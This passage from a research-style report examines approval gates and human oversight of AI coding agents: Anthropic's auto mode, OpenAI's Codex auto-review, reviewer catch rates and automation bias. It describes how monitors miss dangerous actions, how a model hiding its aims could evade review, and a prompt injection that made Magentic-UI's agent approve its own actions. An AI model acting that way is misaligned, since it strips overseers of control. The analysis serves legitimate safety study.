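The current rules are stricter about what counts as approval. According to Anthropic's documentation, a user who wants to clear a block must name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. For example, "You can force-push" does not clear a block unless the user also names the branch. The approval normally covers only that one action. Some blocks stay in place whatever the user says. To send data outside the company, for example, a user must leave auto mode or run the command herself. These rules target the right error, but Anthropic's August article gives no new miss rate for real overeager actions, so it is hard to tell how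 much they helped.

A user can also forbid actions in conversation. If she writes "don't push until I've reviewed it", the classifier blocks pushes until she lifts the ban, even if the agent decides that the condition has been met. The ban exists only in the transcript, so it is lost if her message disappears when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space.

### Ten thousand gated actions

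Anthropic hasn't published what share of the actions that reach its classifier are dangerous, so the table uses a hypothetical rate of 20 in 10,000. It applies the March rates for ordinary work and real overeager actions.

| | No gate | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions blocked | 0 | 19 | 17 |
| Dangerous actions that run | 20 | 1 | 3 |
| Harmless actions blocked | 0 | 848 | 40 |

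With both stages, the gate blocks 57 actions, 40 of them harmless. If all 57 went to a supervisor, she would soon start approving them without checking, as in the refund example with few bad refunds. In auto mode, they go back to the agent first. A false alarm usually takes only one more attempt and a little computing to resolve. Claude Code notifies the user of the block, but the agent carries on without waiting for her. This makes frequent false alarms much more tolerable than if each one stopped the work until somebody answered.

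The table also shows that removing the reasoning stage would stop about two more dangerous actions but block about 800 more harmless ones, or nearly 400 for each additional dangerous action stopped. Few people would accept that for everyday programming. It might be worthwhile for commands that touch a bank's live database, where a company could reasonably run the fast filter alone and send whatever it flags to a person.

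If a gate lets through three dangerous actions in every 10,000 calls, and a developer's agent makes 200 gated calls a day, three dangerous actions will run every ten working weeks. In a company with 100 such developers, about seven would run each day, though most would probably be recoverable. These totals depend heavily on the assumption that 20 in every 10,000 actions are dangerous. If only two were, fewer than one would run each day across the company, and about 96% of the gate's blocks would be false alarms.

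### Codex reviews only requests to leave the sandbox

OpenAI's gate, auto-review, checks only the actions that Codex's sandbox forbids. Inside the sandbox, Codex can read files, edit inside permitted folders and run local commands without approval, but it has no network access. To do something the sandbox forbids, such as downloading a file or changing one elsewhere on the machine, it must request approval. These requests used to go to the user. With auto-review switched on, they go to a second Codex agent, which in April 2026 ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking set to reason only briefly. OpenAI had found that more powerful models were better at judging both the risk and what the user wanted.

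Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the result with 10,000 actions from a deployment inside OpenAI:

- 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no review.
- 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven.
- After four of the seven denials, Codex found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped and asked the user.

The user was therefore interrupted three times instead of 720. The 10,000 actions here are all of the agent's actions, so these counts are not comparable with those in the worked example above, which included only actions that reached the classifier. OpenAI also warns that the proportions vary with the task and how strict the sandbox is.

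The reviewer approved 713 of 720 requests, which shows that it seldom blocks users' work but not that the approved requests were safe. OpenAI measured its 99.1% approval rate on requests that users had already approved, and it says users sometimes approve commands they don't understand. Some of the reviewer's few refusals may therefore have been correct.

OpenAI measured safety on invented cases because its ordinary traffic contains too few dangerous ones. The reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager actions, including unintended data transfers, weakened security settings and irreversible operations. It denied 99.3% of actions produced by prompt injection in three categories of attack, but 90.2% when the test also included destructive deletions and data tampering. OpenAI says the additional misses were mostly too minor to block, and that its researchers often agreed with the reviewer.

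OpenAI's 90.3% and Anthropic's 83% don't establish that Codex has the better gate, because OpenAI's figure comes from synthetic cases and Anthropic's from 52 real ones. The difference matters because Anthropic's own gate did far better on invented leaks than on real overeager actions. A fair comparison would test both gates on the same actions.

The reviewer also receives more material. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it gets tool results and the progress messages that the agent shows the user, but not the agent's private reasoning, and it can occasionally look something up. It can therefore check whether job abc123 was in the user's list. However, this material also exposes it to hostile text and the agent's own account of events. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled the reviewer into approving commands. It isn't clear whether the additional material caused this, and neither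 company has published a test of the other's choice on its own product.

After a denial, Codex must find a substantially safer alternative or stop and ask. It abandons the current piece of work after three denials in a row, or after ten in the last 50 reviews. A user who disagrees with a denial can approve that exact action for one retry. The retry still goes to the reviewer, which takes the approval into account and may refuse again.

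OpenAI acknowledges that the reviewer examines only requests to leave the sandbox, so it misses damage the agent can do inside it, such as ruining a day's work in a permitted folder. A model deliberately hiding its aims could write a request that looked harmless, or do everything it needed without making one. Trębacz and colleagues say auto-review should not be treated as protection against such a model, or as a guarantee of security in general.

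For these reasons OpenAI does not rely on the gate alone. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the controls around it: lists of allowed and blocked websites, rules that allow or block particular commands, and settings that employees cannot override. Logs record what the user asked for, what the gate decided and what happened next. The documentation also advises users who see too many reviews to adjust the sandbox first, for example by adding a folder that the agent needs, which is better than training people to expect a reviewer that approves everything.

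### Running the command before deciding

Both gates evaluate a command mainly from its text, which doesn't always show what the command will do. For example, programmers commonly type "make clean" to delete temporary files before rebuilding a program, but a separate file in the project determines which files it deletes. A mistake in that file could make the same command delete the program's source code.

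*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a gate called Caper that runs a command before deciding whether to approve it. Caper saves a copy of the agent's working environment and executes the command there with the network turned off. It records which files changed, which passwords or keys the command read and which outside addresses it tried to contact, and condenses this into a report about 99% smaller than the raw record. A model then compares the report with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes and gives the agent the output. If not, Caper restores the saved copy and gives the agent the reason.

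Wu and colleagues compared Caper with six existing systems on 682 programming tasks, each of which could end in harm. With Caper, 6.7% of the tasks did, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% for the others. In a second set of tasks, they paired each dangerous command with a harmless one that had identical text, and Caper blocked only 1.0% of the harmless versions. A gate that checks only a command's text can't distinguish the two, so it must either miss the dangerous command or block both.

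Auto mode was one of the six systems, but it used an OpenAI model as its classifier, so the figures don't describe the product that Anthropic sells. The researchers also tested their own invention and ran each task only once. Still, Caper's advantage is easy to understand, because Caper gives the approver evidence that the other systems lack. Auto mode also gives its approver a little extra evidence by looking up unsaved work.

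The method works only for effects that software can reverse. Caper can restore a deleted file but cannot recall an email or a payment, so it cuts off the network and reports the attempted connection instead. For the refund agent, running the action first would mean paying the customer. A trial run against a copy of the ledger might catch a duplicate refund, but the gate would still have to decide whether to allow the real payment before it was made.

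### From an experiment to the default

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode on 24 March as a preview for customers on one business plan. By 10 July, all Claude Code users could choose it, and on 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic justified the change partly with a study in which auto mode caught far more dangerous commands than paid human testers.

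Auto mode became the default later for larger customers. In September, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* still listed manual approval as the starting mode for Enterprise plans and for anyone using Claude through a cloud provider such as Amazon. Recent versions start in auto mode on every plan and provider when someone is working in a terminal or in the code editor VS Code, except in organisations with settings for American health-privacy law. Unattended runs are also an exception. They start in manual mode and refuse any action that would need approval unless the developer has arranged for it in advance.

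The classifier's default model has also changed, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March to Claude Sonnet 5 now, and users can choose a different one. In many sessions, though, Anthropic's servers do the checking as part of the agent's own requests. The published error rates by stage are for the March version, and a new classifier or agent could have raised or lowered them. With the default settings, the agent and the classifier come from the same model family, which tends to make their mistakes more alike.

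In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans, starting the following week. This extends the gate to many people who don't write code. Anthropic notes that its safety figures are specific to Claude Code. They come from commands in software projects, where version control can often undo a mistake, so they are weak evidence about the gate's safety when an agent answers someone's email or edits a shared calendar.

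Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, is especially concerned about scheduled jobs, which can run with every password and key connected to an account while a classifier, rather than a person, approves their actions. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. For actions that must never happen, it tells companies to write a deny rule in settings their staff can't change. Claude Code applies that rule before the classifier sees the command, so the classifier's interpretation of the conversation can't change the outcome.

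## How much do human reviewers catch?

Claude Code used to leave users to decide whether to run a command, but in auto mode it makes that decision for them. Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic tried to measure how many dangerous commands users would have stopped themselves, since what they lost by the change depends on that number.

The company paid 1,053 professional testers, through a research vendor, to take part in a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and answered permission requests. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one request, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving the command did not run anything dangerous. The testers knew the study was evaluating them but not which behaviour it was measuring.

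Testers blocked the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers blocked only six that auto mode allowed.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
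| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If every command had needed approval from both the tester and auto mode, the two together would have stopped 943 (89.6%), six more than auto mode alone (89.0%). A person would have had to read every request to stop those six.

People also seem more likely to miss the commands that auto mode's classifier misses. Testers blocked 14.6% of the commands it caught but only 5.2% of the 116 it missed. If the testers' errors had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of those 116 instead of 6.

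If the testers had been able to overrule the gate and had made the same choices, only the 137 commands (13%) that both they and the gate blocked would have stayed blocked. A warning from the gate would presumably make a person look harder, but the experiment didn't test this.

The testers were working on someone else's code in an artificial environment, where approving a bad command had no consequences for them. A developer whose own files are at risk has more reason to read the request and knows which folders matter. But the testers' job was easier in one respect, because the commands they reviewed were clearly dangerous. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it gives no false-alarm rate for either side in this experiment.

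Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people rather than tracking one person through a session. Fatigue and habit are the obvious explanation for the drop, but the testers who had already answered 50 requests may also have clicked quickly from the start. If fatigue is the cause, asking people to approve more actions can make a system less safe, as *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues, because routine requests use up the attention needed for dangerous ones.

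### A simulated day with seven unwanted actions

People caught far more in an independent experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an assistant through a scripted day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these, and the other seven went beyond those tasks, for example by reading the user's private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the tasks and about 6% of the required ones.

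That catch rate is more than four times the one in Anthropic's experiment, probably for several reasons. Each request described in plain words what the assistant would do and whose data or money it involved. There were only 18 requests, and more than a third were unwanted, so participants had reason to expect more unwanted ones.

The two experiments also differ in what counts as a miss. In Yan's, 30 of 34 participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, a call nobody had requested but many people might welcome. Only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Participants probably thought through some of these approvals, whereas it is hard to think of a good reason to approve a clearly dangerous command.

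For a second group, a model approved routine actions and sent the rest to the participant. It escalated all seven unwanted actions and three required ones, but participants still approved 46% of the unwanted actions.

A third group wrote rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Each rule could allow the action, forbid it or have the assistant ask first. The group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unwanted actions the assistant asked about. It blocked only about 40% of unwanted actions overall, yet its members felt as much in control as people in the other groups did.

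### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real work, using Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged for review. It included only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the harm done, with overwriting a scratch file counted as 0 and deleting rows from a live database as 7. The model also graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

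Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm at level 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. Such unrequested harm was more common with manual approval at every level of severity.

These figures don't establish that auto mode prevented the harm. Users chose their own mode at the time, and those who switched to a new feature may have had different projects or habits from those who stayed with manual approval. The percentages could also depend on how sessions were selected. If the safety software flags a session because auto mode blocked something, the auto mode group would include many sessions in which nothing bad happened, which would lower its percentage without any reduction in harm.

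People don't always read the commands in manual sessions, either. By June 2026, 49.5% of active terminal users had written a rule that let at least some shell commands run without asking for approval. Some of the harm in the manual sessions may therefore have come from commands that nobody saw before they ran, in which case the comparison is partly between auto mode and no review.

### What a 3% rejection rate means

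Claude Code users reject only 3% of permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve requests by reflex, but careful users would also reject few requests if few were dangerous. If 20 in every 10,000 requests were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.8% of all requests, and someone who never looked would approve 100%. To measure attention, one has to know which requests were dangerous, as Anthropic did in its experiment.

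Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. People evidently do push back when they object to something, but this isn't a catch rate either. Someone may reject a plan because she has thought of a better approach or wants one step changed, and asking for another draft takes little effort. A plan also contains more decisions than a single command, so there is more to disagree with. More careful reading of plans would explain the gap between 39% and 3%, but the gap could also arise if people read both equally well. Planting faults in plans and counting how many people noticed would help separate the two explanations.

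People's settings are better evidence that they find the requests a burden. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point switched off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of another 115, warns designers not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, because it may reflect fatigue.

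*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the approval request showed a command but not its effect on the users' files, so users had too little information to judge it. A few reports involved both.

Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't necessarily review its actions carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference small enough to be chance. An agent's actions need to be reviewed separately from its code,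 because a command that leaks a password may leave no trace in the finished code.

Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. This association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more freely. Developers who inspected line-by-line changes to the code were less likely to approve four of the seven action types without close review, including destructive commands. The survey relied on developers' own accounts of their habits and can't establish cause and effect.

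### Approving less and interrupting more

Some people who stop approving individual actions supervise by interrupting the agent instead. In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of millions of interactions with its agents. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new Claude Code users let every action run automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with roughly 750 sessions of experience. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

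Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users approve each step, so they seldom need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, which moves them from being in the loop to being on the loop. In the text reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that part of the shift may simply reflect users changing a default setting as they got to know Claude Code, which required manual approval by default at the time.

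A rise in interruptions doesn't show that experienced users catch more errors. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% were because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The study doesn't measure how many harmful actions users missed while watching. Someone who lets an agent run can also interrupt it only if she is looking at the screen.

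### The ironies of automation

Engineers knew long before coding agents existed that people are bad at watching a machine that usually works. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, examined operators who oversaw automated industrial plants and aircraft. Citing earlier experiments on attention, she wrote that even a highly motivated person can pay attention for only about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to monitor for faults, but someone still has to notice when the alarm stops working.

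Such an alarm is useful because it sounds only when something may be wrong. A permission request also interrupts the developer for a decision, but if the agent asks before every command, the requests don't indicate which commands may be dangerous. Making people do something visible doesn't ensure that they pay attention. Bainbridge noted that managers often had operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

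Bainbridge's more serious irony is that a company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working properly. If the computer makes decisions because human judgement isn't good enough, the operator has no sound basis for choosing which decisions to accept. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". This irony doesn't apply to every decision an agent makes, because users who know less about programming than the agent still know what they asked for.

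Automation also erodes the skill that supervision requires, because an operator who only monitors gets no practice. Yet she usually has to take over when something has gone wrong and the job demands more skill than normal. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most spending on training. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed case studies three decades later and found that technology had become faster and more reliable, but the ironies Bainbridge described remained.

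The comparison with an industrial plant is limited because a coding agent can wait an hour for an answer, whereas some of Bainbridge's operators had to act within minutes or seconds. A developer who is willing to spend the time can also read the agent's code and test it. How often she finds a fault by doing so is a separate question from how often she stops a bad command.

### When the code looks fine

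Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short Python programming tasks and a coding agent to write the solutions. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another two, the supplied checks failed and a comment pointed out the fault. In the last two, the checks passed, but the code broke a less obvious requirement or failed in an unusual case. Participants were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

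Participants readily noticed the visible failures but found and fixed the silent defects in only 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, although the longer time presumably includes the repair.

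Skill in Python helped. Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although the study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. One interviewee feared that agents would leave programmers with less practice. If so, agents may weaken the skill that seems to help most in checking their work.

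Participants resolved 28% of silent defects in the first half of the study and 51% in the second half, after seeing the results for their first three solutions. Practice may account for some of the gain. Their confidence hardly changed.

A visible failure also seemed to make people more alert briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, but Dissanayake and colleagues still found a difference after adjusting for the task.

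In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), 12 people found errors in an agent's work faster with a redesigned interface, but when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

### Wrong advice and good judgement

People in these studies looked for faults in an agent's work, but automation bias can also affect experts who examine the original evidence themselves. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

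When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. For very experienced radiologists, it fell less, from 82.3% to 45.5%. The AI was simulated, so these figures measure how people respond to advice they think comes from a machine, not how often a real product would mislead them.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, looked for signs that doctors had simply adopted a chatbot's assessments. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't, and the two groups' diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but the comparison doesn't measure whether doctors would have caught a wrong assessment.

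*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the largest body of evidence on whether a person improves on an AI system. It combines the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. It reports the differences as Hedges' g, which measures them in standard deviations; by convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

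On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two performed better alone (g = −0.23). The combination did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues give the example of an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same design for two tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%, which is worse than the AI alone. In identifying birds, the AI alone was again right 73% of the time, but people alone reached 81% and the two together 90%, which is better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust their own judgement.

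A 2024 trial with 50 doctors had results similar to those for the hotel reviews. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that doctors with access to a language model scored 76% on diagnostic cases and doctors without one scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

These findings don't carry over directly to approval gates. In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues studied, the person made the final decision and could override good advice. A supervisor who can only veto work that the gate has approved cannot let through anything it has blocked, though she can reject good work and slow everything down. The experiments also predate today's agents.

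They do suggest that a person is likely to help when a request is vague. A classifier seems better than most users at recognising a command that is dangerous in almost any setting. But when Ji and colleagues tested auto mode on vague requests, it missed most of the actions it should have stopped. The user who wrote a vague request usually knows what she meant, so she may help the gate as the bird-watchers helped the AI. Nobody has yet published a test of how many of those actions the users would have caught.

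The average may also underrate what people can learn to do. Berger, Burton and colleagues reanalysed the same experiments in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026). Only ten of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants were told the right answer after each case. When the AI explained its advice but participants did not get this feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better (g = 0.30), although the uncertainty interval includes zero. None of the experiments deliberately varied feedback, so other differences between them could explain the result.

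Permission requests provide almost no feedback of this kind. A developer who approves a harmless command without reading it gets the same result as one who studied it, and a leaked password may go undiscovered for months. The refund supervisor could get some feedback if the shop told her each week which of her approvals had been wrong. Planting false requests, as Anthropic did, would produce feedback faster, but Bainbridge advised against staging failures to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting the system.

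## Which decisions should be put to a person?

People catch few faults when most of the requests they see are routine, so a supervised system should send them fewer, better-chosen requests. The developer has to decide when in a job a person should step in and which cases justify interrupting them.

### Four points for review

In the refund job, the supervisor could review the agent's plan before it starts, answer a question halfway through, approve a payment just before it goes out, or check a sample of finished refunds the next day.

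A plan review prevents misunderstandings about the task. If the agent plans to refund every duplicate charge since January, the manager can tell it in one sentence to refund only last week's, before it starts. She needs to see the steps in plain words, the assumptions behind them (such as what counts as a duplicate) and what the agent will be able to change. In a plan review, she can't catch a fault that shows up only in the data, or a mistake the agent makes later in carrying out a good plan.

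People already make most planning decisions when they use Claude Code, and they reject far more plans than individual commands. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. These figures are rough because a model identified the decisions and judged who made each one. Judging a plan takes knowledge of the task more than skill in programming. An accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which rules a bookkeeping script has to enforce counts as an expert in Anthropic's analysis. Sessions whose users seemed to be novices at the task ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or better.

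An agent can ask a question mid-task when it encounters something nobody foresaw at the start. Suppose it finds that some customers paid with gift cards that have since expired. It can ask whether to issue new cards or refund the money another way. To answer, the supervisor needs to know what the agent found, what the options are and what it has already done. Her answer stops a wrong guess from affecting the rest of the job, but the agent will ask only if it notices that it is guessing.

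Approval just before an action is the last chance to prevent harm, whatever the cause. The supervisor can stop a refund to the wrong customer even if a hidden instruction has redirected the agent. She needs to see the recipient, the amount, the charge being refunded, and the ledger entries themselves instead of the agent's description of them. She also needs to know whether the shop could get the money back. Releasing finished work, such as a report or a letter to a patient, needs the same kind of review. If the supervisor discovers only at this stage that the agent misunderstood the job, the work it has already done may be wasted.

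Checking a sample of finished work comes too late for the cases in the sample, but it can stop a fault from recurring. It also shows how often the automatic checks pass bad work, provided the sample is random and includes refunds that no check flagged. If 5% of refunds are wrong, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one wrong refund. If 0.5% are wrong, the chance is only 26%, so sampling is much better at finding common faults than rare ones. The reviewer needs the original records and, if possible, the outcome, such as whether the customer complained.

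### When is a request worth making?

Suppose an action has a probability p of causing harm, and the harm would cost L. If the action is harmful, a reviewer has a probability q of stopping it. Her review costs c, including the delay. Without a review, the expected loss is pL. With one, it is p(1 − q)L + c, because she misses some of the harm. A review therefore lowers the expected cost when:

p × q × L > c

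The table applies this rule to invented cases in which each review costs $3. The two values of q are close to the catch rates in Yan's simulated day (60%) and Anthropic's experiment with paid testers (14%).

| Action | p | q | L | p × q × L | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $900 refund, attentive reviewer | 2% | 60% | $900 | $10.80 | Yes |
| $900 refund, inattentive reviewer | 2% | 14% | $900 | $2.52 | No |
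| $900 refund the shop can usually recover, attentive reviewer | 2% | 60% | $235 | $2.82 | No |
| Deleting the only copy of a ledger, inattentive reviewer | 0.5% | 14% | $50,000 | $35.00 | Yes |

The shop should not send refunds to the inattentive reviewer, even though they are just as risky, because she would remove only $2.52 of the $18 expected loss on each one. It should instead improve the review or reduce the risk another way, such as with a stricter ledger check. If showing her the ledger entries raised q from 14% to 60%, her review would save another $8.28 per refund.

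In the third case, the shop recovers the money three times out of four and spends $10 on staff time each time it tries. This lowers the expected loss from a bad refund to $235, so it is better for the shop to pay first and check a sample later. When an action can't be undone, L stays high and even a poor reviewer may be worth her cost, although keeping a backup of the ledger would be far cheaper.

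The rule leaves out good refunds that the reviewer wrongly refuses, so c must include their cost. It also treats each request separately, although extra requests may make a reviewer less attentive to the others. A request that looks barely worthwhile under the rule may therefore not be worth making.

If an automatic gate has already screened the actions, q has to be the reviewer's catch rate on the harmful actions the gate let through. In Anthropic's experiment, testers caught a much smaller share of those actions than of harmful actions overall.

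### Magentic-UI: sharing a task with its user

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source prototype from Microsoft Research that lets a person intervene at stages from the plan to the finished answer. A lead agent directs other agents that browse the web, write code and handle files. It treats the user as another member of the team and can assign them a step.

If a request is unclear, the lead agent first asks a question. It then writes a plan as a short list of steps. The user can edit the steps directly or ask for changes in a message, and work starts only after she accepts the plan. A plan written as a program, like CaMeL's, can express more complicated work, but Mozannar and colleagues chose plain sentences because more people can check them. For example, if the plan is to look for a laptop charger on Amazon, a user who knows that only the manufacturer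 sells the official one can change that step.

Once work has started, the user can pause it, take over the browser, perhaps to solve a CAPTCHA, and then hand it back. The agents can also ask the user for help, but they are instructed to try everything else first.

Each action passes through an approval gate, called an action guard, before it runs. The developer has labelled each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file always requires the user's approval, and scrolling down a page never does. Clicking a button could open a menu or buy a flight, so a language model decides whether that click needs the user's approval. The labels act as a rough estimate of L that the developer makes in advance and the agent can't influence.

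Mozannar and colleagues measured how much a user's help improved the agents' performance on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web searches, reading files and calculation. They used language models to simulate two users. One was a stronger model than the agents, and the other was the same model as the agents but had a human-written plan for solving each question.

| | Correct answers | Tasks in which the agents asked for help |
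|---|---|---|
| Agents alone | 30.3% | – |
| With a stronger model as the user | 42.6% | 4.3% |
| With a user who had a written plan | 51.9% | 10% |

The agents' requests for help can't account for most of these gains. The user with the written plan raised accuracy by 21.6 points, but the agents asked for help in only 10% of tasks. Even if every request had turned a wrong answer into a right one, accuracy would have risen by only 10 points.

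The simulated user also commented on the agents' plans and supplied the final answer in the 18% of tasks where the agents gave none. The experiment doesn't separate these contributions. The written plans often included the answer, and the user revealed the answer in about 6% of the tasks that the agents answered themselves.

Mozannar and colleagues call the results a lower bound, because a real user can step in without being asked. But a real user also gets bored and may not have a correct plan to consult. The experiment is good evidence that agents lack useful information, but weaker evidence that a typical user would supply it.

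### What users wanted to see

Twelve people also used Magentic-UI for an hour, supervising three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting recipes and comparing the prices of aquarium tickets. They often edited the plans, usually to add a preference the agents had no information about.

Participants' views on approval fit the rule fairly well. They wanted to approve payments, emails and subscriptions, but six saw adding an item to a shopping basket as low-risk and thought it didn't need approval. Three disliked having to approve a change to the plan when they had just requested that change. But five wanted more questions when a request left something open, and two of them preferred to get several questions at once. Four wanted the option to change an action as well as to approve or reject it.

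Participants generally preferred screenshots to text for checking finished work, and many found long histories of the agents' actions overwhelming. They didn't always correct the faults they noticed. One participant saw that the agent was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial website but decided to trust the result anyway.

An approval screen also has to be inaccessible to the agent. When Mozannar and colleagues turned off Magentic-UI's safeguards, instructions hidden in a web page led the agent to log in to its own control screen and approve its own actions. With the default safeguards on, none of their 24 attack scenarios succeeded.

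### Why an agent's confidence is a poor guide

A developer might have the model estimate p itself and ask for help when it is unsure, but the model may ask too rarely. With the written plan available, Magentic-UI's agents asked for help in 10% of tasks and still got 48% of the answers wrong. Their instructions discouraged interruptions, which explains some of this, but an agent also can't ask about an error it doesn't suspect.

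The same agents detected failure much better when something outside the model revealed it. In WebGames, a set of browser puzzles, the page displays a password once the agent has solved the puzzle. Magentic-UI changed its plan in 52.9% of these puzzles, close to the share it failed. GAIA questions provide no such signal, so the agents had to judge for themselves whether they had finished.

Suppose the refund agent mistakes subscription renewals for duplicate charges and is 99% confident about each one. For a $300 refund and a reviewer who catches 60% of errors, setting p to 1% in the rule makes a review worth $1.80. That is less than its $3 cost, so the agent doesn't ask for one. But all these refunds are wrong, so the true value of p is 100% and each review would be worth $180. Hostile text can also raise a model's confidence, which would let an attacker avoid review.

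A model's confidence may help rank cases if someone has compared it with actual results on similar work. Otherwise, evidence from outside the model is better. Checking a random sample of finished refunds gives an error rate for each type, and software can detect that a customer is new or that two checks disagree.

An unusually long run can also be a reason to involve a person. On WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on real websites, Magentic-UI's successful runs took a median of 114 seconds, while its failed runs took a median of 237 seconds. Harder tasks probably take longer and fail more often, but run time can still help predict failure.

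### g-AMIE: the doctor decides what to tell the patient

In medicine, a licensed professional generally has to take responsibility for a diagnosis or treatment, whether or not the review is worth what it costs. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett et al., 2025) tested a system built around that requirement. The system, g-AMIE, is a version of Google's medical chatbot AMIE. It asks a patient about symptoms and medical history but withholds any diagnosis or treatment advice specific to that patient until a doctor has reviewed it.

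One agent talks with the patient by text. A second agent checks each reply for individual advice before the patient sees it, and can rewrite it up to three times. A third agent then writes a medical note and drafts a message to the patient. The note contains the patient's account, any measurements, possible diagnoses and a plan. The doctor can edit nearly all of the note and message. She then sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. She doesn't have to be present during the conversation, so the patient can have it at any time.

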